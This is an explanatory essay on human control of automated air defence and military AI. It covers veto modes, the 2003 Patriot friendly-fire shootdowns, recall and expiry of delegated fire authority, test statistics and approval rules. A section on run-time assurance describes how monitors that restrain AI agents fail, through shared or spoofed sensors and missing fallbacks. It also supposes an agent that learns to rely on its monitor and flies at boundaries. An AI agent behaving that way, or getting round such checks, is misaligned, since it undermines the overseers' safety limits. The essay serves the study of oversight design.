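With five attackers, veto mode does less harm if shooting down a friendly aircraft is less than five times as bad as letting an attacker through. With one attacker, shooting down a friendly aircraft would have to be less than a fifth as bad. A mode that suits a mass missile attack therefore becomes dangerous when many friendly aircraft are flying, and someone has to be responsible for changing the mode.

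Some systems let operators veto an engagement late by aborting the interceptor in flight. If the battery launches at both unexamined objects at the last moment, 110 seconds after detection, the operator can finish a fifth check before the interception, but a sixth would end ten seconds too late.

Verney and Vinçotte (2021), in *Human-On-the-Loop*, propose veto as the basic mode for fighter crews who take over battle management in the cockpit. They see "no evident ethical issues" with it if the AI is trusted and reliable. That condition is the main difficulty, because crews that trust the AI have less reason to look for the errors they are supposed to veto.

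### Automating one function at a time

Approval and veto concern only one part of the work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offer a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. The four functions are acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and each can have its own level of automation, from manual to fully automatic. The battery could detect objects automatically, suggest an identity, leave the decision to fire to a person, and then guide the interceptor automatically. Koch's cognitive machines cover acquisition and analysis and his volitive machines cover execution, with the choice of action falling between them.

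Under their framework, designers judge each level of automation mainly by its effects on people: workload, situational awareness, complacency and loss of skill. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of an error would be. By these criteria, software might be acceptable for tracking but not for firing, even if it were equally reliable at both.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and Wickens, 2013) combined 18 experiments and found a trade-off between routine performance and performance when automation fails. While the automation worked properly, more of it improved routine performance and, less clearly, reduced workload. When it failed, people who had relied on more automation performed worse and understood the situation less well. One reason is that a long period without failures makes operators complacent.

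The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that models of this kind predict how operators behave in complex systems, and want research to move from artificial tasks to real operating environments. Their objection weakens the case for using a scale to choose the right level of automation, but there is still a need to test how crews cope when a particular system fails. Air defence has a well-documented case of such a failure.

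### The Patriot accidents of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army missile system that has been in service since the 1980s. Its semi-automatic mode requires the operator to approve each engagement, and its automatic mode gives the operator a veto. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army's research into the human causes of Patriot accidents, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, among many more aircraft, and its crews had early guidance not to use the automatic mode. The Army came to rely on that mode after using it against Iraqi ballistic missiles in 1991.

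During the invasion of Iraq, on the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The Royal Air Force inquiry, summarised in the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the battery's software had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. The software's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.

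The crew queried the aircraft's identification equipment and got no reply. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and nothing in the cockpit indicated it. The battery could send encrypted queries but lacked the codes for the simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through another battery's radio and saw little of the wider air picture.

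The crew had about one minute to decide. They followed the rules for self-defence and fired. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. The inquiry found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing.

On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Hawley, after the loss of the Tornado commanders had wanted a second look before any shot, so units stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby to keep them from firing. When a missile track appeared, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic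 missiles, so the first available launcher fired.

US Central Command described a deliberate launch. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command found that two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, that their matching reports made them "increasingly confident", and that the command centre then ordered two missiles launched. Hawley says that radar interference created a false track and that the interceptor, finding no missile there, homed in on the jet. The two accounts require different safeguards. If Central Command is right, the crews mistook a shared error for independent confirmation, much as a fusion post does when it counts one report twice. If Hawley is right, an order had an effect that the person who gave it did not intend.

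Automation also did what the Army wanted. Defense Science Board (2005), a report by advisers to the US defence secretary, calls the Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their assigned areas, and none caused damage or deaths. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, so two mistaken engagements amount to one per 20,500 sorties. But they made up 18% of the 11 engagements by US units. As with the "hostile" flags, a tiny error rate among a huge number of friendly aircraft makes a large share of the shots mistaken.

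The crews had reasons to favour speed. One type of Iraqi missile had a flight time of three to four minutes, according to slides from an MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) course on the Patriot. The slides say that a missile the crew failed to stop could kill thousands of people, while a mistaken shot would kill fewer than ten. If the missile would kill 1,000 and the mistaken shot ten, the threshold formula for rules of engagement would justify firing at anything more than 1% likely to be a missile. Deaths on that scale would be plausible mainly with a chemical, biological or nuclear warhead. If a conventional missile would kill four people and a misidentified aircraft carries two, the threshold rises to 33%.

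### Causes and changes

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, places most of the blame on decisions made long before the war. Operational tests had shown that the system misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully correct the problem and crews did not learn about it in training. The general who asked for Hawley's research described Patriot crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army drilled routines instead of judgement and often put inexperienced people in key posts. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also eroded officers' skill in following other air traffic.

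After the second accident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this took the Patriot "out of the fight", because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask. Iraq fired no more missiles that the Patriots had to stop, so the restriction was never tested. Fourteen years later, the Air Force still held the authority to engage.

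Other changes gave people better information. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radio links for battalion command posts and software that better identifies and classifies objects. The commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended that every aircraft test its identification equipment with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every type of failure. US instructors began teaching crews how to question a classification.

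These changes did not solve the training problem. By 2017, training was not much longer, crews still moved on before they were fully proficient, and similar incidents occurred in tests when events did not go as planned. Friendly fire also remains a danger in the region. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, notes that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15Es in March 2026.

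### From an order to a chain of commands

In Hawley's version of the F/A-18 accident, the tactical director did not know, or forgot, what the order would do in the current mode. Volitive machines make this problem more common because they expand one short order into many commands. When the battle manager orders fighters to intercept and identify the unknown aircraft, the software could work as follows:

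1. It records the task, the deadline and what the order does not permit, in this case firing.
2. It divides the task into parts, such as keeping a radar on the track, choosing fighters with enough fuel, calculating their course and reserving a data link.
3. It checks each part against the rules of engagement and the battle manager's authority.
4. It shows the battle manager the main consequences and waits for consent.
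5. It sends the commands, compares the results with the plan and reports any deviation.

The fourth step is the safeguard missing in Hawley's version. Before anyone made the launchers ready, the display could have shown the warning "Battery 2 will fire automatically at track 7." The warning has to describe what the order would do in the system's current mode, because the same order would have been harmless in approval mode.

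A machine that expands an order can also end up making decisions. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) hold in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* that people must make all moral decisions, while machines may carry out decisions that people have already made. A guided torpedo clearly carries out a human decision. An unmanned vessel programmed to neutralise whatever it classifies as a threat is a harder case, because its software has to interpret what counts as a threat. The researchers accept that drawing the boundary takes expert judgement.

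An order's wording largely determines how much the machine has to interpret. "Intercept and identify track 7" lets it make choices about route and fuel, whereas "protect the airfield" lets it choose whom to attack. *Stop Saying "AI"* uses the term "full mission autonomy" for systems that receive a broad goal and plan their own attack. Designers can limit what a broad goal permits by requiring new consent whenever a plan adds a type of action that the order did not name, such as jamming or firing.

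### Four limits on delegated authority

Deciding in advance gives people more time to think but less accurate information. van Diggelen and colleagues therefore recommend settling as many moral decisions as possible beforehand, and keeping real-time control for late adjustments. Koch's "box" around automated fire already limits its area, time and target type. A limit on the number of engagements is a useful addition:

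| Limit | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A closed sector over the sea | Shots at aircraft on other routes |
| Time | 02:00 to 03:00 | Action on an outdated order |
| Target type | Ballistic missiles only | Automatic fire at objects classified as aircraft |
| Number | Two engagements | Repetition of the same error |

The limit on target type is the weakest. Allowing the system to engage only missiles would not have protected either aircraft in 2003, because it had labelled both as missiles.

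A limit on the number of engagements helps most when a fault affects many tracks. If a battery with 16 interceptors starts classifying returning aircraft as missiles, a limit of two stops it after the second engagement. An enemy could use up the allowance with two cheap decoys, so when the battery reaches the limit, it should switch to approval mode and alert the commander, who can authorise two more engagements.

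*"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025) describes a framework in which people define and validate the objectives, targets and restrictions that a system works within. It argues that existing army procedures already give commanders acceptable, though not absolute, control of this kind. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives" to preserve moral and legal responsibility for autonomous weapons, and notes the need to model what happens when several systems overlap. For example, two batteries that are each allowed to fire two interceptors could fire four at the same misidentified aircraft. A shared limit would prevent this, but the batteries need a working link to keep count. Without that link, each should fall back on a fixed share of the limit.

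### Expiry, recall and lost contact

If a commander recalls authority early and the battery does not reply, the commander cannot tell whether the recall or the reply was lost. Further confirmations do not remove the doubt, because the last message can always be lost. Authority that expires at a set time avoids the problem because it requires only a clock at each end. Until the authority expires, the display should read "recall sent, not confirmed", and friendly aircraft should treat the battery as armed.

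How long an authority should last depends on whether it is worse for the commander to be unable to stop the battery or for the battery to be unable to fire. If a one-hour authority has run for ten minutes when contact fails, the commander may be unable to stop the battery for the remaining 50 minutes. A five-minute authority limits that time to five minutes, but an enemy could then disarm the battery by jamming its link for five minutes. Commanders can allow longer periods over a closed sea area than beside an airliner corridor. The clock that times the authority must also keep running without satellite signals, because an enemy can falsify them.

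Each system needs a default action for when it loses contact, and that action should suit its task. An uncrewed aircraft searching for targets could lock its weapons and return by a set route. Friendly air defences must know that route, because an aircraft that returns without identification signals may look like an attacker. The Tornado was following the published return procedure, but the planners had not accounted for the positions and firing arcs of the Patriot batteries.

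A missile battery cannot withdraw in the same way. It could continue to engage ballistic missiles until its authority expires, after which an officer on site would have to approve each shot. The loss of the Tornado shows the danger of exempting self-defence from such limits. The battery had poor communications and little outside information, yet it was still allowed to fire at anything that seemed to be attacking it. A stricter default might have required the classification to persist for several more radar updates. That would probably have saved the Tornado, but it would also have delayed firing at a real missile.

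### A state to stop into

An operator who presses a stop button may want to prevent new launches, abort interceptors in flight, return to approval mode or switch everything off. If the button's function isn't defined in advance, the programmer ends up choosing among these. US air-defence procedures distinguish "cease fire", which lets missiles in flight continue, from "hold fire", which also requires crews to stop those missiles if they can.

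The system must also be able to remain safely in its stopped state. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. It could lock its weapons and circle at a set height, but it would need another instruction for when its fuel runs low.

In Hawley's account, standby was a poorly defined stop. It kept the launchers from firing but left the automatic mode active, so ending the stop started an engagement. A safer design would always return the system to approval mode when a stop ends and require a separate order to resume automatic fire.

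Stopping a defensive system can also kill people. If one of six tracks looks friendly, the operator must be able to spare it without exposing the airfield to the other five. The control that stops fire on one track should therefore be as easy to reach as the control that stops the whole battery. The display should also show how long the operator has left to abort each engagement. If a command takes three seconds to reach an interceptor, an abort sent less than three seconds before impact will arrive too late. Any officer in the chain of command should be able to stop an engagement, but only the person with authority to engage should be able to restart it.

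### Handovers and teams

During a change of shift, two commanders may each believe that the other is in charge. The outgoing commander should keep the authority until the incoming commander accepts it, and the system should show everyone which commander holds it. Before accepting, the incoming commander needs to see which delegations are active, when they expire, how many engagements remain and which tracks are in doubt. The incoming commander should confirm each delegation separately, because the predecessor's reasons for it may no longer apply.

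Handovers from software to people are harder because they tend to happen when something unusual occurs. Scherrenburg, in *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, describes missile defences that respond automatically within set parameters once every subsystem signals "green", and warns of events outside those parameters. An operator who receives such an event from the software at the last second has not been given control. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that the operator then becomes a scapegoat for design faults.

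The time budget sets the minimum notice for this handover. An operator who needs 15 seconds to take in the situation and 25 to check an object must receive it at least 40 seconds before the last possible launch, which is 70 seconds after detection. After that, the software should apply the default that the commander chose for unexamined objects and record that nobody checked them.

Van Diggelen and colleagues treat people and machines as a team whose division of tasks can change with circumstances. In the attack on the airfield, the software could rank the most doubtful objects first for one operator to check. A second operator could watch the whole picture, keep in touch with headquarters and hold the stop control. The team would lose the four extra checks the second operator could have made, but that operator would have time to notice that several tracks share the same fault or that a friendly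 formation is due back.

The size of the team also has to allow for emergencies. *Stop Saying "AI"* predicts that the mental demands on a commander will grow with the number and sophistication of the aircraft in a combat wing. If each uncrewed aircraft needs 15 seconds of attention every two minutes, eight take up all of a commander's time. A pilot who can spare half of that time can supervise four, but only while none of them has a problem. If one needs a full minute, the pilot has no time left for the other three.

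Assigning roles well does little good if the crew does not understand the system. Hawley, who has grown less optimistic about automation over 35 years with the Patriot, wants crews to train on difficult cases so that they learn when they can trust the system and when they must look closer. He argues that without this expertise, the system is in effect fully automatic, whichever mode the crew has selected.

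### Can people keep superiority at machine speed?

Koch demands that people always keep full superiority of information and options. Verney and Vinçotte argue that in missile defence and very intense combat, people can no longer apply sound judgement. In their view, only a rule-based AI could then take control, for a limited time and after extensive testing. Both worked for Airbus, which had a commercial interest in the Future Combat Air System. But Hawley, who has no such interest and is more sceptical of automation, agrees that a mass ballistic missile attack can overwhelm operators who must take part in every engagement.

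Some attacks leave too little time for a person to check the target before firing. The radar with a 20-metre antenna would first see an object flying five metres above the sea at about 28 km. At 600 metres per second, the object would arrive in 46 seconds, less than the 50 needed for processing and the interceptor's flight. A faster interceptor might save the airfield, but probably not if a 25-second check were added. In such a case, the commander must either authorise fire in advance or accept that the object will get through. Koch's "always" therefore cannot mean that a person knows more than the machine about every object before it fires. He is unlikely to mean that, since he accepts that fully automated weapons may sometimes be necessary.

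Even when engagements happen too fast for people to check each one, people can still close the airspace, choose the limits, decide how many engagements to allow and keep a working stop control. The Patriot offered little of this. Hawley describes its automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which operators could influence an engagement. Its designers could have built in more of these points despite the speed of the missiles.

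A software error can itself create the shortage of time. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had only a minute because their software had wrongly classified the aircraft as an approaching missile. A short wait would probably have revealed the mistake. Before accepting that a type of engagement is too fast for human judgement, an air force should ask how often the software mistakes slower or friendly objects for that type of target.

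People can therefore keep superiority of options at machine speed if they exercise it early enough. Superiority of information is harder to keep, because a commander who authorises automatic fire at 02:00 cannot know that a damaged friendly aircraft will return at 02:40 without identification signals. The authorisation is easiest to justify where the commander controls who may enter the area, as in a closed sector over the sea. It is much harder to justify in skies like those over Iraq in 2003, where coalition aircraft flew more than 4,000 sorties for every missile that the Patriots engaged.

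## Testing the system and approving it for service

A commander who authorises automatic fire over a closed stretch of sea relies on being able to call it off. Engineers cannot build that ability, and testers cannot measure it, until someone decides how quickly the withdrawal must work, in what conditions, and how often it may fail.

### From a principle to a pass mark

For the missile battery, an illustrative requirement might read:

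"The battery shall launch nothing under the withdrawn authorisation three seconds or more after the commander presses the recall control. It shall meet this limit in at least 99% of recalls while six objects approach and jamming blocks one message in five."

The clock starts when the commander presses the control, so the three seconds include the time the recall takes to cross the jammed link. If the clock started when the battery received the message, the system could pass even if the recall took 20 seconds to arrive. The requirement covers only new launches, so interceptors in flight need a separate limit.

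An ordinary crew works at the real consoles with simulated launchers. The testers jam the link, start the attack and call for the recall at a moment the crew cannot predict. They should also time how long the commander's staff take to find and press the control. If this takes eight seconds, the order can take up to 11 seconds to have any effect even if the battery meets its requirement.

If 1% of recalls failed, a run of 299 without a failure would occur slightly less than 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495). The pass mark is therefore 299 successes in a row, which shows with 95% confidence that the battery meets the 99% requirement. Testers who want to allow one failure need 473 recalls. They have to choose the rule before they start, because otherwise they could extend a failed test until it passed. If engineers repair a fault during the test, the count restarts, since the earlier trials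 tested a different system. At 20 recalls a day, the shorter test takes 15 days. Other conditions, such as a change of shift, need separate trials.

Even a battery that passes may miss the limit in one recall in a hundred. The authorisation therefore also needs an expiry time, which works without a link and testers can check separately.

### Finding the requirements

IEEE 7000, a standard from the international engineers' association IEEE, gives a method for deriving requirements from ethical values. According to Technology and Society, IEEE approved the standard in June 2021, and it has four main processes: exploring how and where people will use the system, collecting and ranking the values it affects, turning these values into requirements, and designing according to risk.

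As Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, explain, the project team and outside stakeholders answer three questions. They ask what good and harm the system would do at scale, how it would shape people's character in the long term, and which principles they want to preserve. The team groups the answers under "core values" and identifies the "qualities" that support or undermine each one. Every pair of value and quality then leads to an "ethical value requirement", with a testable threshold where possible. For the recall, the chain might look like this:

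| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Core value | Human control |
| Quality | The commander can take an authorisation back |
| Ethical value requirement | Withdrawal works quickly, even under jamming |
| Technical requirement | No new launch after three seconds in 99% of recalls |
| Organisational requirement | An officer with authority to recall is on duty whenever automatic fire is active |

The last row is easy to forget because no software can satisfy it. The international edition of IEEE's *Standard model process for addressing ethical concerns during system design* (2022) emphasizes traceability. An inspector should be able to trace the three-second limit back to the value behind it, and that value forward to the test.

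Spiekermann and Winkler warn against starting from a standard list of values. They describe students who assessed a system for tracking older customers in a fashion shop. A group that had read such a list put privacy first, while a group that visited the shop and talked to customers put helpfulness first. A team designing a missile battery might likewise start with "transparency" and never learn from pilots that they care most about getting home past the battery.

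The evidence for the method is limited. Students who applied it to a telemedicine start-up found 54 possible harms and 63 benefits, so it can widen the search, but their results do not show that the resulting products are safer. Spiekermann was also vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard. In air defence, some of the people most affected, such as civilians on the other side, cannot attend a workshop. The method also ranks values instead of trading one against another. For example, requiring a second officer to confirm a recall would protect against false orders but delay real ones, and ranking these values does not determine how many seconds of delay to accept.

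Koch objects for a different reason. He respects the intention but argues that free societies require people to observe laws, not to share the values behind them, and that talk of "community values" can put belief above law. He would therefore start from binding norms. Spiekermann and Winkler partly meet this objection because their ranking must take laws and human rights agreements into account. Norms alone would not be enough, since no treaty sets a time limit for a recall.

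### Human control as six measurements

A NATO research group, HFM-330, worked for four years on how to build human control into military AI. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, presents an approach based on the group's work. It treats control as a matter of degree along six dimensions. The tests in the table are examples for the missile battery.

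| Dimension | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | The operator can engage, wait or refer the decision upwards in every trial |
| Ability to change what the system does | A recall takes effect within three seconds |
| Time to decide | At least 25 seconds remain for each check in 95% of attacks |
| Understanding of the situation | Operators can say which of the nearest aircraft are climbing |
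| Understanding of the system | Operators can name the current mode and any failed sensor |
| Ability to predict | Operators can say what an order will do before they give it |

For the last three, testers can stop a simulation without warning, blank the screens and question the crew. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 accident is right, the officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" did not expect one to fire, so the prediction test would have been the most useful one for that system.

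HFM-330 also drafted model requirements, but left the decisive quantities in square brackets. One requires a system to provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation and act. Each project has to replace the brackets with its own figures and acceptance tests. This is reasonable because a missile attack and a planned strike need different figures, but it leaves the most contested decisions open. A supplier free to fill in the brackets could declare five seconds sufficient, so the air force should set the figures before it signs a contract.

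Boardman and McNeish place human control at every stage of the system's life. Designers provide the recall function, testers time it, crews then practise it, and mission planners choose an expiry time that suits the expected jamming. After each operation, staff report late recalls to the designers. The paper also warns that people can control each system separately and still lose control of the combination. For example, two batteries might each pass the recall test alone but fail it together because their messages compete for the same link.

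### How many trials a rare failure needs

Some errors are so harmful that even one in a hundred is far too many. Suppose the battery mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile with probability p each time one flies past. The chance of n flights without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean run:

upper 95% bound ≈ 3 / n

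The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Error rate to rule out | Trials without an error | Time at 100 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 82 years |

A single error in 30,000 trials raises the bound from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,300.

In the 2003 Iraq campaign, US Patriot batteries mistakenly engaged coalition aircraft about once per 20,500 sorties. At that rate, a peacetime trial with 1,000 friendly flights would have had a 95% chance of no mistaken engagements. To show that a successor does better, testers would need about 61,500 flights without a mistaken engagement, 1.5 times as many as the coalition flew in the campaign.

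Civil aviation sets a far stricter standard. For airliner electronics, Hobbs and Li cite a catastrophic fault rate of about one in a billion, which the industry counts per flight hour. A thousand aircraft would have to fly day and night for more than 340 years to demonstrate that rate. Manufacturers therefore rely heavily on design analysis, duplicated equipment and strict rules for writing software. These methods work less well for neural networks. An inspector can trace a conventional requirement to particular lines of code, but no line in a network corresponds to "recognise an airliner". Duplicating the network does not help either, because every copy makes the same mistakes.

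### What simulated trials are worth

Software might run 30,000 simulated attacks overnight, but the formula counts them in full only if they are independent. Suppose testers write 30 scenarios and create 1,000 variants of each by slightly changing the wind, speeds and starting times. If the scenario alone determines whether the software makes a mistake, they have only 30 trials, and the bound is about 10%. In practice the variants make some difference. Survey statisticians use this approximation for grouped data:

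effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of variants per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 trials provide only as much information as about 300 independent trials, which raises the bound to 1%. Testers therefore learn much more from new scenarios than from more variants of old ones.

The result also applies only to the conditions that the simulator includes. A simulator in which identification equipment always works would never have revealed the danger that the USS Gettysburg faced. Suppose a simulator omits conditions found in 1% of real situations, and the software errs in 5% of those situations. The software's overall error rate is then at least 1 in 2,000, however many simulated trials it passes.

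A digital twin, a simulation that engineers keep matched to a particular real system, can narrow this gap. Koch and Keisinger (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, want digital twins to accompany development from the start. They also require real-world tests and outside audits, possibly by certification authorities, before a system enters service. After an exercise, testers can feed the recorded data into the twin and compare its results with what happened. If the twin predicted that a recall would take two seconds and the real one took five, its other timings are doubtful too. Twins are good for finding failures, which testers can then try to reproduce on real equipment. They provide weaker evidence that failures are rare, because data from routine flights mainly make them accurate for routine conditions.

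### Testing the crew and the software together

Testing the crew and the software separately and multiplying the results can understate the risk of mistaken engagements. Suppose the software mislabels one friendly aircraft in 1,000 and crews catch 90% of mislabelled aircraft in tests. Multiplying these rates gives one mistaken engagement per 10,000 friendly aircraft. But if the tests used obvious errors, and crews catch only 40% of the errors the software actually makes, the true rate is about one in 1,700.

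Testers can evaluate the software and crew together without running 30,000 trials with a crew. They can collect mistakes the software makes in simulations and insert them among correct labels in crew exercises. A few hundred such mistakes are enough to measure the share that crews catch, and the Ethical AI Demonstrator could serve as a test bed. That share may be low, since participants in the used-car experiment overrode fewer than half of the wrong recommendations. Designers should not assume that a human check makes the system ten times safer until a trial with realistic errors has shown it.

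The choice of crew also affects test results. HFM-330's model requirements refer to "appropriately trained" people, but Patriot crews often moved on before they were fully proficient. A trial with the developer's best operators would overstate what such crews can do.

### AI in the box

Developers can limit the harm a learned component's mistakes can do, instead of proving that it never makes a dangerous one. Koch (2019), in *FCAS*, calls this "AI in the Box" and wants to enclose learned algorithms in a box of model-based ones. Developers would have to show that the whole system behaves predictably, copes with unknown influences and changing conditions, and loses performance gradually when parts fail.

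Koch does not say how to build the box. Flight-control engineers have a well-developed method, run-time assurance, in which a simple program watches a complex one and overrides it when necessary. Suppose an AI agent flies an uncrewed aircraft near closed airspace:

1. The monitor reads the aircraft's position, speed and direction several times a second.
2. The switching condition determines when the agent loses control.
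3. The fallback is a fixed manoeuvre, in this case a steep turn away from the boundary.

The switching condition has to leave room for the fallback. For an aircraft flying straight at the boundary:

switching distance = turn radius + speed × delay + margin for position error

At 250 metres per second and a 60-degree bank, the turn takes the aircraft 3.7 km closer to the boundary. A two-second delay adds 0.5 km and the position margin adds 0.3 km, so the monitor has to take over 4.5 km from the boundary. If it waited until 3 km, it would act too late to prevent the violation.

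Engineers can check such a program line by line, whatever the agent does. They still have to test whether the agent flies well, but the safety of the boundary no longer depends on the agent. Hobbs and Li consider run-time assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced control systems. The complex component in their scheme can be a person, such as the pilot in the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system.

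### Where the box fails

A monitor can enforce only rules whose conditions it can measure. It can keep an aircraft out of closed airspace because the boundary is a set of coordinates. To enforce "never fire at an airliner", it needs reliable data on which tracks are airliners, and those data may come from the same learned classifier it is supposed to restrain. A second classifier could act as the monitor, but engineers would then have to prove that it works. In air defence, a monitor can therefore limit area, time and the number of shots much better than it can prevent mistaken identity.

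Monitors also fail if they share the agent's sensors. If an enemy shifts the satellite-navigation signal by 5 km, both programs will place the aircraft outside the closed area even after it has entered. The monitor needs a second source, such as inertial navigation, which calculates position from the aircraft's own movements.

Some situations have no safe fallback. Turning away from closed airspace could take an aircraft within range of an enemy missile. A missile battery that stops firing when its monitor detects a fault may let an attacker through. Two monitors can also conflict if one triggers a climb to avoid the ground and the other triggers a descent to avoid a second aircraft. Engineers have to rank the fallbacks in advance and test the combinations.

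Too much caution also causes problems. If the monitor took over at 10 km instead of 4.5 km, it would interrupt many harmless flights, and crews might switch it off. Hobbs and Li recommend adjustable settings because missions differ in how much risk they justify. In this example, a commander could increase the distance but should not be able to reduce it below 4.5 km.

An AI agent that always trains with the monitor on may also learn to depend on it, flying straight at boundaries because the monitor always turns the aircraft away. Testers should therefore run some simulations with the monitor off and record how often the agent crosses a boundary.

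### Updates and tools written in two weeks

A test result applies only to the version tested. Boardman and McNeish call for a new assessment whenever a system is retrained, used in a new environment, or connected to other systems. If a full test takes 300 days and developers retrain a classifier every month, they will replace each version before its test is finished.

A practical compromise is to run the new version beside the old one on recorded data, without letting it act. If the two disagree in 50 of 30,000 independent cases, analysts can concentrate on those 50. If none is a new dangerous error, the update probably introduces such errors in fewer than 1 in 10,000 similar cases. Developers must not see the recordings beforehand, because they could tune the software to them. Recordings cannot show how a crew will react to different labels, so the update still needs a smaller trial with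 people.

The DASH teams built their tools in about two weeks. Even if they had run 100 trials a day from the first day, with no errors and no changes to the code, they could have ruled out only error rates above about 1 in 470. That much testing is acceptable for an experiment, or for a tool whose plans people have time to check, but not for software that can release a weapon. An air force can still develop quickly if it gives new tools no authority to act and changes the recall, the limits and the expiry clock only after full tests.

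AI-written code makes testing harder. In *INSIGHT* (2026), INCOSE's systems-engineering magazine, Cody and Beling argue that testers must examine the process that generates software as well as the finished product. They ask whether machine-written tests cover the full range of operating conditions or merely repeat normal behaviour. If one model writes both the code and the tests, both can also contain the same misinterpretation of a requirement. For example, if both wrongly started the recall's three-second clock when the battery received the message, the faulty code would still pass. Someone who did not work on the code should therefore write the acceptance test from the original requirement.

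### Airbus's assessment of its own plans

In *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, Azzano, Boria and seven other Airbus engineers examine eight uses of AI planned for the Future Combat Air System. They rate three as relatively uncritical: cyber security, operator training and reducing life-cycle costs. The other five are mission planning, situational awareness, flight control for swarms, target identification, and threat analysis with weapon aiming. The engineers write that some of these five could become critical through misuse or too little human control.

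They also concede that no strict division is possible, because the uses affect one another. Among the "uncritical" uses, cyber-security software that isolates a suspicious data link could cut off a recall, and a training system that rarely shows false alarms could teach crews to trust the classifier too much, as happened with the Patriot.

Azzano and colleagues then applied ALTAI, a checklist from a European Commission expert group, to target identification. They found that about 90% of the questions on transparency and accountability were fully applicable. This shows that a checklist designed for AI in general suits a military system, but it doesn't show that the system would pass. They left five other topics for later, including the two that matter most for preventing a mistaken attack, human oversight and technical robustness. The paper is a useful start by people who could change the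 design, but it contains no test results.

### Who approves what

The oldest approval rule, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, obliges states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The article sets no test method or pass mark, and states do not have to publish their findings. The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews weapons under its own rules. Lawyers reviewing an AI weapon need measured error rates to judge whether it distinguishes soldiers from civilians, and a later update can make those rates obsolete.

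The 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09 requires weapons with autonomous functions to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and to undergo realistic testing, with further testing after changes. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before they enter service. Several types are exempt from this senior review, including supervised systems that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by firing at objects, such as incoming missiles, and not at people. That exemption covers much of what a Patriot does in automatic mode, although such systems must still meet the design and testing rules. The directive does not cover software that is not part of a weapon system, so it could leave out a stand-alone planning tool even if the tool's ranking influences every attack.

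Britain's JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive, is broader, covering defence AI in general from research to daily use. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. Its breadth makes it better suited to air command and control, because fusion and planning software can contribute to a wrongful attack without being a weapon. But broad rules do not set a pass mark for a particular system, so each project still needs its own.

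Aviation has the most detailed technical standards, but they only partly fit machine learning. DO-178, the main standard for aircraft software, depends on engineers being able to trace code to requirements. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for uncrewed aircraft, describes how to confine complex functions with run-time assurance. A classifier has a clearer route to approval than an AI pilot. Hobbs and Li found in 2023 that the main European studies on certifying neural networks concentrated on tasks such as perception, and that reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error, needed more research. The European aviation regulator's 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works with them, but leaves more independent systems to later guidance.

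These rules would work better together if each approval listed the software version, the conditions tested and a date for reassessment. A battery approved for a closed stretch of sea would then need new evidence before it could fire automatically beside an airliner corridor.
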